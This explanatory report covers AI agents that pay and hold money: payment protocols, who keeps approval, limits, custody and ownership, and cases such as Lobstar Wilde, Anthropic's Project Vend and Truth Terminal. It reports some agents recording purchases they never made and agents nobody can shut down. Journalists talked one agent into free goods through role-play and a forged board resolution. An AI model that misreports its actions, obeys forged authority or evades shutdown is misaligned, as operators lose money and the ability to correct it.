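# AI agents that spend and accumulate their own money without human approval

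## What it means for an agent to control its own funds

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and can normally stop it. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers, card networks and cryptocurrency firms built ways for agents to pay for things such as goods in online shops, access to data and computing time. Under some of these arrangements a person approves each payment, while under others the agent pays without asking, either within rules a person set beforehand or with no human involvement.

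The phrase "an agent with its own money" covers everything from a chatbot that fills in a checkout form to a program with sole access to a cryptocurrency account. To tell these arrangements apart, one has to know how the agent holds money and which powers over it people have kept.

### Cards, accounts and keys

The simpler method is for the operator to let the agent use the operator's bank account, for example through a card number or a login. When the agent pays by card, its language model produces a request that specifies the merchant and the amount, ordinary software passes the request to the card network, and the bank that issued the card accepts or declines it. The account stays in the operator's name. The bank can block the card, and the cardholder can dispute a charge.

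The alternative is a wallet, which is software that holds a secret key for moving digital money. The money is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a bank. To pay, the wallet writes a message that transfers a sum from one address to another, signs it with the key and sends it to the network. The network's computers check that the signature matches the address and that the address has enough money, then record the payment in the ledger. Whoever has the key controls the money. The computers do not check who or what produced the signature, so an agent that can make the wallet sign can pay without registering or identifying itself anywhere.

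*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, describes the key to an agent's funds as a bearer asset. Like a banknote, it works for anyone who has it. Web services, by contrast, can restrict what each access key they issue to a program allows. The survey also stresses that nobody can cancel a blockchain payment once the network has confirmed it. The payer gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it. An agent that signs a faulty transaction may therefore lose the money for good, a more serious result than the wrong forecast it would get from a faulty request to a weather service.

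Agents pay mainly in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Most other cryptocurrencies swing in price, which makes them awkward for buying things. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), points out that stablecoins are more centrally controlled than the rest of the blockchain world. A handful of companies issue them and keep the backing funds at large banks. Two of these companies, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens when sanctions require it. A freeze does not undo past payments, but it stops whoever holds the key from spending the tokens that are left.

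A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money, releasing it only under the rules in its code. An operator can put an agent's funds into such a contract and limit payments to, say, 50 dollars a day. The network will then reject any payment that would exceed the limit, even if the agent has signed it.

### x402 and AP2

Two protocols, or shared rules for how programs exchange messages, often come up in discussions of agent payments. The first, x402, lets a program request something on the web and pay for it in the same exchange. According to Fachler, writing for the Stellar blockchain's foundation, the agent requests a resource, the server replies with a price, the agent authorises a stablecoin payment, and the server delivers the resource. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote the protocol and then gave it away. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a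 nonprofit that looks after open-source projects, launched a 40-member body to run it, with support for cards as well as stablecoins. Its members include Visa, Mastercard and Google.

The name x402 comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's early designers included for browsers that would pay for content as they went. Hardly anyone used it, which Allen and colleagues attribute to people finding it tiring to judge whether each page was worth a few cents. Agents can decide much faster, and their users can set a policy instead of approving every transaction. The volume of payments could be very large. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, wrote in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* that sites on its network already send bots more than a billion 402 codes a day. No person could review payments on that scale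 one at a time, so much of the commercial case for x402 depends on agents paying without human approval of each transaction.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user authorised in cryptographically signed documents called mandates. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the project page now lists it as donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one mandate secures what the agent is buying and a linked one secures the payment, and both can serve as evidence in a dispute. The user does not have to be present at the purchase. *Agents of Commerce*, an account of the 2025 version, gives the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get a certain pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. The agent asks the buyer to authorise a maximum price, a size and a colour beforehand, so the buyer does not have to approve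 the purchase on the day.

### Four powers over an agent's money

When someone claims that an agent controls its funds, any of four powers may have passed out of human hands.

Approval is a human decision to allow a particular payment before the agent makes it. The power to set limits is the ability to decide in advance how much the agent may pay, and to whom or for what. Something outside the agent, such as a bank, payment company or smart contract, must enforce these limits. An instruction telling the agent to spend less than 100 dollars does not count, because it relies on the agent to comply. Custody is the practical ability to move, freeze or take back the money. Ownership is the legal question of whose money it is.

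A person or firm can give up any one of these and keep the other three. A firm that gives an agent a prepaid card with 500 dollars on it and reads the statement at the end of the month has given up only approval. A user who confirms every purchase but has set no cap has given up limits, and can avoid a very large bill only by paying attention to each confirmation, which is harder on a busy day.

An agent can share custody of money that its operator owns. For example, a smart contract might release money only when both the agent's key and the operator's key have signed. The operator can refuse any payment, can write a daily cap into the contract, and may own all the money in it. But the operator cannot withdraw the money alone, and if the agent's key is lost, the funds are stuck.

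Ownership is the easiest to separate from control, because people often control money they don't own. An investment manager approves payments, sets limits and operates accounts that belong to clients, and an agent's operator may do the same with customers' money. An operator can also own everything in a wallet but have no access to its key, and a court judgment confirming ownership would not let the operator move the funds.

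### Four arrangements compared

The table below applies the four powers to a shopping assistant, a business agent, an agent with a treasury under human review, and an agent that holds the only key.

| Arrangement | Who approves each payment | Who sets limits | Who has custody | Who owns the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant with a card (ChatGPT Wallet at launch) | The user, every time | The card issuer; limits set by the user are planned | The card issuer and the user | The user |
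| Business agent with a budget | Nobody | The operator | The operator and its bank | The operator |
| Agent with a treasury that a human vets | The human | The same human, often informally | Whoever can use the key | The human, or a legal entity set up for the purpose |
| Agent with the only key | Nobody | Nobody, unless a smart contract does | The agent, plus the issuer if the money is in stablecoins | A person or company, or nobody clearly |

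OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for its "dots", personal agents that run errands for a user. Adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use it with an American Visa, Mastercard or American Express card, which they add once. When a dot finds something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that every purchase requires this check. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026) reports that each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

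The card network issues a token only after the approval. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. When the agent pays with it, the charge goes to the real card, but neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. The user keeps the card's usual protection in disputes, such as one over a defective item. Despite the name, this is not a wallet in the sense used above, because no key gives the agent control of the money. An agent that malfunctioned between purchases would have nothing to spend.

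Whether an agent can spend its money also depends on the shop. The tokens work with existing checkout pages, but Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that fraud filters may still reject legitimate purchases. Some companies block agents deliberately. Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced a ban in the week of the launch.

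OpenAI intends the approval step to be temporary. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters". The user would approve spending limits, categories of purchase or time periods in advance. Among the four powers, limits set by the user would replace approval of each payment, while custody and ownership would not change.

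In the opinion piece *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) welcomes that change. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, dismisses an agent that needs approval for every purchase as "a faster checkout button". But Wagman also recognises that a spending limit doesn't ensure that the agent buys what the user wants. In one example, a family gives its agent 5,000 dollars to book a holiday, and the agent stays within budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. AP2's mandates help somewhat because they can record conditions as well as amounts, but a signature proves only what the user authorised, not that the agent understood it.

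A business agent with a budget already works without approval. The operator puts money in an account, tells the agent to run something with it (a shop, in the case of Andon Market) and checks the results later. The agent chooses suppliers and prices. The operator doesn't see purchases before they happen, but can still read the statements and stop the spending by cutting the budget or cancelling the card, though the agent may have made many purchases by then.

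An agent with a treasury is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what "vetting" means. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with cryptocurrency holdings whose creator reviews what it does. If money cannot move without the human's signature, that is full approval. If the agent can sign by itself and the human only reads along, the human can object but does not approve the spending, and even that oversight lasts only as long as the human keeps it up. The two arrangements look the same from outside, and press accounts of an AI's fortune seldom make clear which one applies.

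In the remaining arrangement, the agent holds the only key. Algithami sorts the ways of connecting agents to blockchains into types, which include agents that only read the ledger, prepare transactions, act under delegated authority, or sign on their own. Signing alone does not make an agent the sole holder of its key. Whoever administers the server can ordinarily copy a key stored on it, so many agents with "their own" wallets share custody with their operators, whether or not this is disclosed. To exclude the operator, the agent has to run inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Allen and colleagues caution that users must still trust the hardware's manufacturer and that attackers may break it.

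When people are successfully shut out of an agent's funds, they can't stop its spending by calling a bank or cancelling a card. If the money is in stablecoins, the issuer can still freeze it, which makes the issuer the last human institution with any custody of the funds. Who is responsible for the agent's payments is a separate and largely unsettled question.

### Why a wallet does not make an agent autonomous

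Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because it can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. In their survey's chapter on misconceptions, Allen and colleagues argue that this claim confuses two meanings of "autonomous". The first, which they call *intelligence autonomy*, comes from AI research, where an autonomous system acts on its own perception and learning, not only on rules that a programmer fixed in advance. The second, *execution autonomy*, is what blockchain developers mean when they call a smart contract autonomous: it is very hard for outsiders to tamper with, censor or shut down.

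A wallet provides neither. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy already, and a balance of a thousand dollars does not make the underlying model any better at reasoning. As for execution autonomy, the agent still runs on a server, and an administrator who could switch the server off yesterday can do so after the agent acquires a wallet. What the agent gains is automation, that is, the ability to trade and pay without waiting for a person. It does not even need a blockchain for that, since programs can and do use conventional financial systems. The advantage that the survey grants to blockchain payments is neutrality: the network treats an agent's transaction like anyone else's and is hard to censor. (A shop that does not want agents as customers can of course still refuse to sell.)

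This argument is fairly persuasive, partly because several of the survey's authors work for blockchain companies, and Juels is also chief scientist at one, so they would have more to gain from the opposite conclusion. But the argument covers only the wallet, and money is useful for what it buys. An agent that can rent a second server is in a different position from one that cannot, even if the wallet has changed nothing about the first server. The survey treats agents that nobody can shut down as a separate danger, and includes a cryptocurrency wallet among the things they might have. Such self-sovereign agents, which fund themselves and can move between hosts, need several abilities besides paying.

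The risks in the rest of this report apply mainly to the business agent with a budget and the agent that holds the only key, because no person approves their payments. ChatGPT Wallet at launch and the vetted treasury do require approval, so they are useful comparisons for as long as that requirement lasts. The business agent is by far the more ordinary case, and its operator and bank can still try to correct its mistakes. Payments by the agent that holds the only key are final, whether they were mistaken or deliberate.

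## What human approval does, and what is lost without it

Having a person review and approve each payment request does five things. The person may catch a mistake, such as an extra zero, recognise a con that has fooled the agent, or see that an accurate and honest purchase doesn't serve the operator's purpose. Waiting for approval also slows the agent down, and afterwards there is a particular person who approved the payment. An operator who removes approval loses all five, and a safeguard that replaces one may do nothing for the others.

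### Catching mistakes: Lobstar Wilde

Around 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Pash wrote in the announcement, "Told him make no mistakes" (quoted in HODL FM, 2026). Evidently nothing outside the agent limited the size of its transfers.

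The agent also had an account on the social network X. Strangers soon created a memecoin, a token with no business behind it, and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. According to ForkLog, they gave the agent 5% of the supply. SolanaFloor reports that the agent regularly tipped users small amounts of LOBSTAR, often with a sarcastic remark. One user then wrote that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $310, for treatment. The agent tried to send roughly that much in LOBSTAR but sent all the LOBSTAR it had.

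The blockchain shows a transfer of about 52.4 million tokens, which Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values at $441,788. That figure is the number of tokens multiplied by the market price, but a seller could not be sure of getting that much, because large sales of a thinly traded token push its price down. ForkLog puts the value at about $250,000, and the recipient received only about $40,000 for the part they sold.

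The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misread request, while observers cited by Whale Alert suspect a decimal or interface error. The second explanation fits better with SolanaFloor's report that the agent meant to send about $300, which would mean it understood the request well enough but got the quantity wrong.

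A person would have had a good chance of catching this error, but only if the approval screen converted the amount into dollars. At that day's price, $310 was about 37,000 LOBSTAR. Someone who saw only "52,400,000 LOBSTAR" might have seen nothing odd in another large number. Approval prompts for coding agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, typically because it showed a command but not its effect.

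The case also shows a weakness in a common substitute for approval, giving the agent only as much money as one can afford to lose. Pash put in $50,000, but the agent gave away tokens nominally worth almost nine times that, because other people could also pay into the wallet.

### Resisting people who trick the agent

The lobster story was hardly convincing, but it accounts for little of the loss, since the agent had meant to send only a small tip. Customers caused a far larger share of the damage in the vending machine experiments by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

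In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, which tests agents by letting them run businesses, restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic employees asked for discount codes and got them, used them to argue down prices Claudius had already quoted, and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a 25% employee discount in a shop where 99% of customers were employees, Claudius agreed and announced an end to the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic reports that Claudius also lost money without being persuaded to, by pricing metal cubes below cost because it hadn't researched what they cost, and that for a time it told customers to pay into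 an account it had made up.

By December 2025 the shop had newer models, a customer database and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so an argument that worked on one tended to work on the other.

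In this second version of the shop, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. The check protected the shop from bad purchases but not from discounts, free goods and store credits, which did not require Claudius to buy anything. If an operator approves every purchase but lets the agent set prices, the shop can still lose money to customers.

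In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025). Joanna Stern, the journalist in charge of stocking the machine, describes what happened in an article republished by To Vima. Claudius kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut all prices to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

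The Journal then tried the version with Seymour Cash in charge. Cash refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter produced a forged document about the company's legal purpose and forged minutes of a board meeting, in which the board suspended Cash's power to approve anything and halted sales for profit. Cash discussed this with Claudius and accepted the decision, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had accumulated more text than it could keep track of, and Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic sells.

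These attacks were invited, involved only snacks, and targeted models that are now more than a year old. Later agents have done better against forgeries. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to trick Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead and refused to buy firearms. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases that it hadn't made, and rushed to order everything the night before the event. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that the machine at Anthropic now performs so well that people could hardly do much better. Andon Labs builds these agents, so this assessment is not neutral.

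Forged minutes can fool people too. But a human approver has the advantage of not having spent 140 messages talking with the person telling the story, and can call a supposed board member to ask whether the meeting took place.

### Checking the purpose

A human approver can catch unnecessary purchases even when the payment involves no error or fraud. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent running a Stockholm café, which Andon Labs opened in April 2026, forgot what it had already ordered and bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of staff. A bank would have seen nothing wrong with these orders, because the supplier was real, the price was presumably normal and the account had enough money. Someone who knew the café would have asked why it needed so many gloves.

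To check a payment's purpose, an approver has to know what the operator wanted, and a payment request seldom includes that. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that when an agent passes work on to other services and agents, one has to ask both whether the account holder authorised the payment and whether each step with economic consequences stayed within the task that the person or firm had delegated. Approving payments one at a time is an imperfect way to check this, because a purpose often becomes visible only over a series of payments. An approver who saw each of the café's napkin orders separately, a few days apart, might well have allowed them all, because one box is a sensible purchase for a café.

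### Delay, and a person who said yes

Waiting for approval gives people time to notice problems, although the wait is usually what operators most want to remove. An Anthropic engineer once proposed that the office shop contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed immediately. The AI agents Claudius and Seymour Cash liked the idea and had already drafted terms for 400 pounds when another member of staff mentioned the Onion Futures Act, an American law of 1958 that bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the plan. Nobody had appointed this colleague to approve contracts; they happened to read the conversation while the deal was still open. If the agents had been able to sign and pay at once, the objection would have come too late. The sender cannot reverse a blockchain payment, so an objection is sure to help only if it comes before the payment is signed.

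Delay also limits how often an agent can repeat an error before somebody notices. Suppose an agent makes 200 payments a day, spread evenly. If it picks up a wrong price or account number at eight in the evening, it can make 100 bad payments by eight the next morning. If each payment needed human approval, those payments would be waiting in a queue.

Finally, approval ties a payment to a person. Gong lists what others in a market need to know once an agent can start payments, including who authorised the action, under what mandate, and how to reconstruct it afterwards. Without approval of each payment, a payment can be traced to whoever started the agent, but that person may never have heard of it. For example, Pash authorised an agent to trade, and it gave away 52 million tokens without anyone's authorisation. People who expect to answer for a decision also have a reason to check it carefully,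 although this helps only if they can tell from the screen what they are approving.

### How carefully people review what agents do

The value of approval therefore depends heavily on whether approvers consider each request carefully. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which ask their users for permission to run commands. Payments may differ, since almost everyone understands a price and far fewer people understand a command. But people approving payments are in a similar position, answering a long series of requests, nearly all of them harmless, while trying to get on with their work.

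In the largest test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual permission prompts. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own money might do better. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which gave it an interest in a low refusal rate.

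Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had allowed every action in advance, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Formal code review, in which a programmer reads a finished change before it enters a project, is more careful than clicking on a prompt, but attention seems to fade there too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects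 over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The study cannot rule out that the agents' code had improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments.

People also don't reliably know when they have checked badly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Those who succeeded took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between.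 These last numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

The study closest to shopping is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which people supervised an agent that used a web browser. In one task, the agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant, who had also asked for two side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people. With the new display, participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

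### What approval costs, and what a cap can replace

Even careful approval may not be worth its cost. Suppose an agent makes 200 payments a day, or 73,000 a year, from a balance of $50,000. One payment in 1,000 is wrong and loses $50, which adds up to 73 errors and $3,650 a year. One payment in 100,000 sends the entire balance to the wrong place, as Lobstar Wilde did with its tokens. That happens 0.73 times a year on average and loses $36,500 a year if the operator refills the balance each time. The rare error loses ten times as much per year as the common one.

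If a bank or smart contract blocks payments above $500, the common errors are unaffected, but the rare one can cost at most $500 each time, or an average of $365 a year.

Checking 200 payments a day at 30 seconds each takes a person an hour and 40 minutes, which costs $18,250 a year if their time is worth $30 an hour. The table compares the options and uses the detection rate from Anthropic's test as the rate for the inattentive approver.

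| Safeguard | Loss from common errors | Loss from rare errors | Cost of checking | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,650 | $36,500 | $0 | $40,150 |
| Approver who catches 13.6% of errors | $3,154 | $31,536 | $18,250 | $52,940 |
| Approver who catches every error | $0 | $0 | $18,250 | $18,250 |
| Cap of $500 per payment | $3,650 | $365 | $0 | $4,015 |

The inattentive approver costs more than having no safeguard. This row probably overstates the cost, because a $50,000 payment among hundreds of small ones would be easier to spot than a dangerous command. But even an approver who never missed anything would cost over four times as much as the cap. The result depends on the size of the payments. Each check costs 25 cents, while the average expected loss per payment under the cap is between five and six cents. For a $5,000 purchase with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worthless,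 the expected loss is $5, so a half-minute check is well worth 25 cents.

The table also leaves out the harm done by waiting for approval. A program that buys data in the middle of a task cannot use an approval that arrives hours later, and a sale may end before the buyer sees the request. Anthropic reports that business users who let the automated check replace permission prompts complete about 25% more code changes, though these users may have been more productive to begin with.

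A $500 cap on the dollar value of each transfer would have let the agent Lobstar Wilde send its $310 tip while limiting the loss from its mistake to $500. Total spending also needs a limit, because an agent that keeps trying can empty a $50,000 balance in 100 payments of $500.

The calculation applies only to errors that each affect one payment. An agent that misunderstands its task, whether through its own mistake or because of something a customer told it, gets every payment wrong. If it makes 200 payments of $50 a day, it uses up $50,000 in five days, with every payment far below the cap. In the newsroom, an $80 limit per purchase did not keep Claudius from losing more than $1,000, partly because it gave away stock, which the limit didn't cover. A cap can therefore replace approval as protection against rare large errors, but not against many small payments made for the wrong purpose.

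An approver who sees only one small payment at a time may also miss that the payments serve the wrong purpose. People seem to engage more when they can see everything an agent plans to do. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3% of its requests to carry out single actions, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may have rejected many of those plans over taste rather than errors, but they were reading them.

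## How agents come by money, and whether they can pay their way

An agent can get money in four ways: a budget from its operator, gifts from other people, payment from customers for goods or work, and profits from trading. Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its tokens by mistake, had a budget and received gifts, and was supposed to add trading profits.

The source of an agent's money determines who can cut it off. An operator can stop refilling the agent's budget, and donors seldom keep giving for long. Only earnings and trading gains could keep an agent running for years after its operator stops paying, but these two sources also have the least evidence behind them.

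### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a simple test for whether an agent funds itself. Over some period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Revenue is everything the agent takes in, and "expected" means the average over good and bad weeks. Inference is the cost of running the language model, which grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes. Tools are the fees for other services, such as a search engine or a second AI model. Cloud is the rent for the server and storage that the agent's own program needs. Transactions are the fees for moving cryptocurrency. Retries are the money spent on failed attempts.

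It is easy to underestimate how much the acceptance rate affects an agent's profit. Suppose a customer pays $20 for an acceptable piece of work and each attempt costs the agent $2. If customers accept every attempt, the agent makes $18 a job. If they accept one in ten, it breaks even. If they accept one in 40, it spends $80 to earn $20.

In 2025, agents succeeded at 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to Qu and colleagues. The test, by Mazeika and colleagues, is made up of real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architecture. The agents did much better on narrower tasks such as writing code, but often failed to deliver complete work of professional quality. Those agents are more than a year old and today's would very probably score higher, so the figure is a starting point but a poor guide to what agents can do now.

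An agent can also meet the condition on average and still go broke. Suppose an agent costs $30 a day to run and gets a $300 job once a week on average, at random times. It would earn an average of $300 a week and spend $210. But if it starts with $100, it can last only three days and eight hours without income, and the chance that no job arrives in that time is about 62%. Self-funding agents therefore need someone to provide a reserve before they can rely on their own earnings.

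The five costs suit an agent that works entirely online. An agent that runs a shop must also pay for rent, wages and stock. Most agents also get free help from people who open accounts or repair tools for them. An operator who counts none of this can easily believe that an agent covers its costs.

Tests of agents rarely show whether an agent can cover its costs, because they tend to measure whether it finished the task and not what it spent. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can complete a job and still lose money on it, and that running costs vary enormously. Some popular agent software uses a lot of text for each task, while the developer of one cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, reports that it costs around a dollar an hour to run in certain set-ups.

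### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the most famous rich agent, did not get its money by meeting this condition. It grew out of an experiment by Andy Ayrey, an independent researcher, who in 2024 set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other unsupervised. According to the online publication Pirate Wires, which interviewed Ayrey, the models produced about 9,000 conversations, including one in which they invented a mock religion based on a notoriously obscene picture from the early web. Ayrey then trained another model, a version of Llama 70b, on Ayrey's own chats with Claude. A coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The resulting chatbot was crude, funny and fixated on the religion, and in July 2024 Ayrey gave it an account on X.

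The AI agent Truth Terminal posted requests for money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) describe the money as a grant in *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode from Andreessen's investment firm.

The larger sums came from a memecoin that Truth Terminal did not create. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that an anonymous user of pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a token, made one called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, after reading the chatbot's posts. Truth Terminal soon endorsed it. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) adds that someone on X asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address to send it some of the tokens, and it replied with one. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by the blockchain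 analysis firm Arkham, reports that in mid-October the wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000 of the wallet's $656,000 total. On 20 October the price reached 52 cents, which made the GOAT alone worth a million dollars.

In November, GOAT's market value was $1.3 billion. By 19 December it had fallen to $510 million (Fortune, 2024), but by then people were sending Truth Terminal other tokens. Truth Terminal had also come up with the idea for Fartcoin, and early buyers gave it a share. Squiffs, in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar*, valued the wallet at $38 million. That included about $14.5 million in Fartcoin (2% of the supply), a larger holding of a token called ZEREBRO, and only $1.5 million in GOAT.

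The wallet may have been worth more than that for a while. The total value of Fartcoin was $725 million when Squiffs wrote, and Pirate Wires reports that it reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. Two per cent of that would be $48 million. But these are paper values, as with Lobstar Wilde's tokens, and Truth Terminal's backers knew it. When they decided to sell some Fartcoin that January, they found a private buyer, who had to promise not to resell in a way that would move the price.

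In August 2026, CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page listed the GOAT token at 99% below its peak price, with a total market value of about $14 million. At that price, the 1.93 million tokens that made Truth Terminal a millionaire would be worth about $27,000, a little over half of what Andreessen originally gave the agent.

### Who controlled Truth Terminal's posts and money

Ayrey has said that Truth Terminal wrote all of its posts, which is compatible with a good deal of human selection. Lazar reports that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts the chatbot would answer. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey describes choosing among different continuations that the model could produce. He also told Pirate Wires that there were things Truth Terminal was not allowed to tweet, and he later added a filter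 to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency promoters. Some control was clearly needed, since Truth Terminal once promoted a token after a stranger threatened to throw the chatbot into a bathtub with a microwave.

Control over the money was stricter. Many people tried to trick Truth Terminal into sending them funds, which Lazar calls pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. In a post relayed by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey confirmed managing the wallet and promised to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent process for deciding what to do with them. In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation, with human custodians who can sign contracts for the chatbot. Ayrey and the foundation's finance committee agreed to the private Fartcoin sale, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*.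 They spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT.

Truth Terminal is therefore one of the agents that need a human signature for every payment. We can learn very little from it about how an agent would behave with its own money, because it has never been able to spend any.

Human approval of payments still did not remove the awkward incentives. Ayrey held 1.25 million GOAT, also a gift, worth over $800,000 in late October 2024, while choosing which of the chatbot's words the public would see. Ayrey recognised the problem and said that trading would be unfair for someone who knew so much about how Truth Terminal worked, but nobody outside could have enforced that restraint.

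Whether these donations were gifts is also debatable. Some donors were fans. Others, Pirate Wires reports, sent tokens in the hope that visibility would raise the value of the tokens they had kept, which makes the donation closer to an advertising fee. Either way, the money came from attention. Such income is hard for an agent to budget on, since the value of the donated tokens can fall by 99%. Other agents would also find it hard to attract the same attention, since only one can be the first AI millionaire.

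Many projects have still tried to build agents that support themselves. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, lets agents with their own wallets compete and reproduce, so that in principle the agents that earn more multiply. Qu and colleagues observe that most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically issuing memecoins, and that one change in a platform's rules could end it. An agent that sells new tokens is also raising money from speculators, and it needs new speculators to keep doing so.

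### Shops that an agent runs

Andon Labs, which ran the vending machines described earlier, has made the most public attempts to have agents earn money from ordinary customers. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift and household goods shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, though Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests its judgement is uneven.

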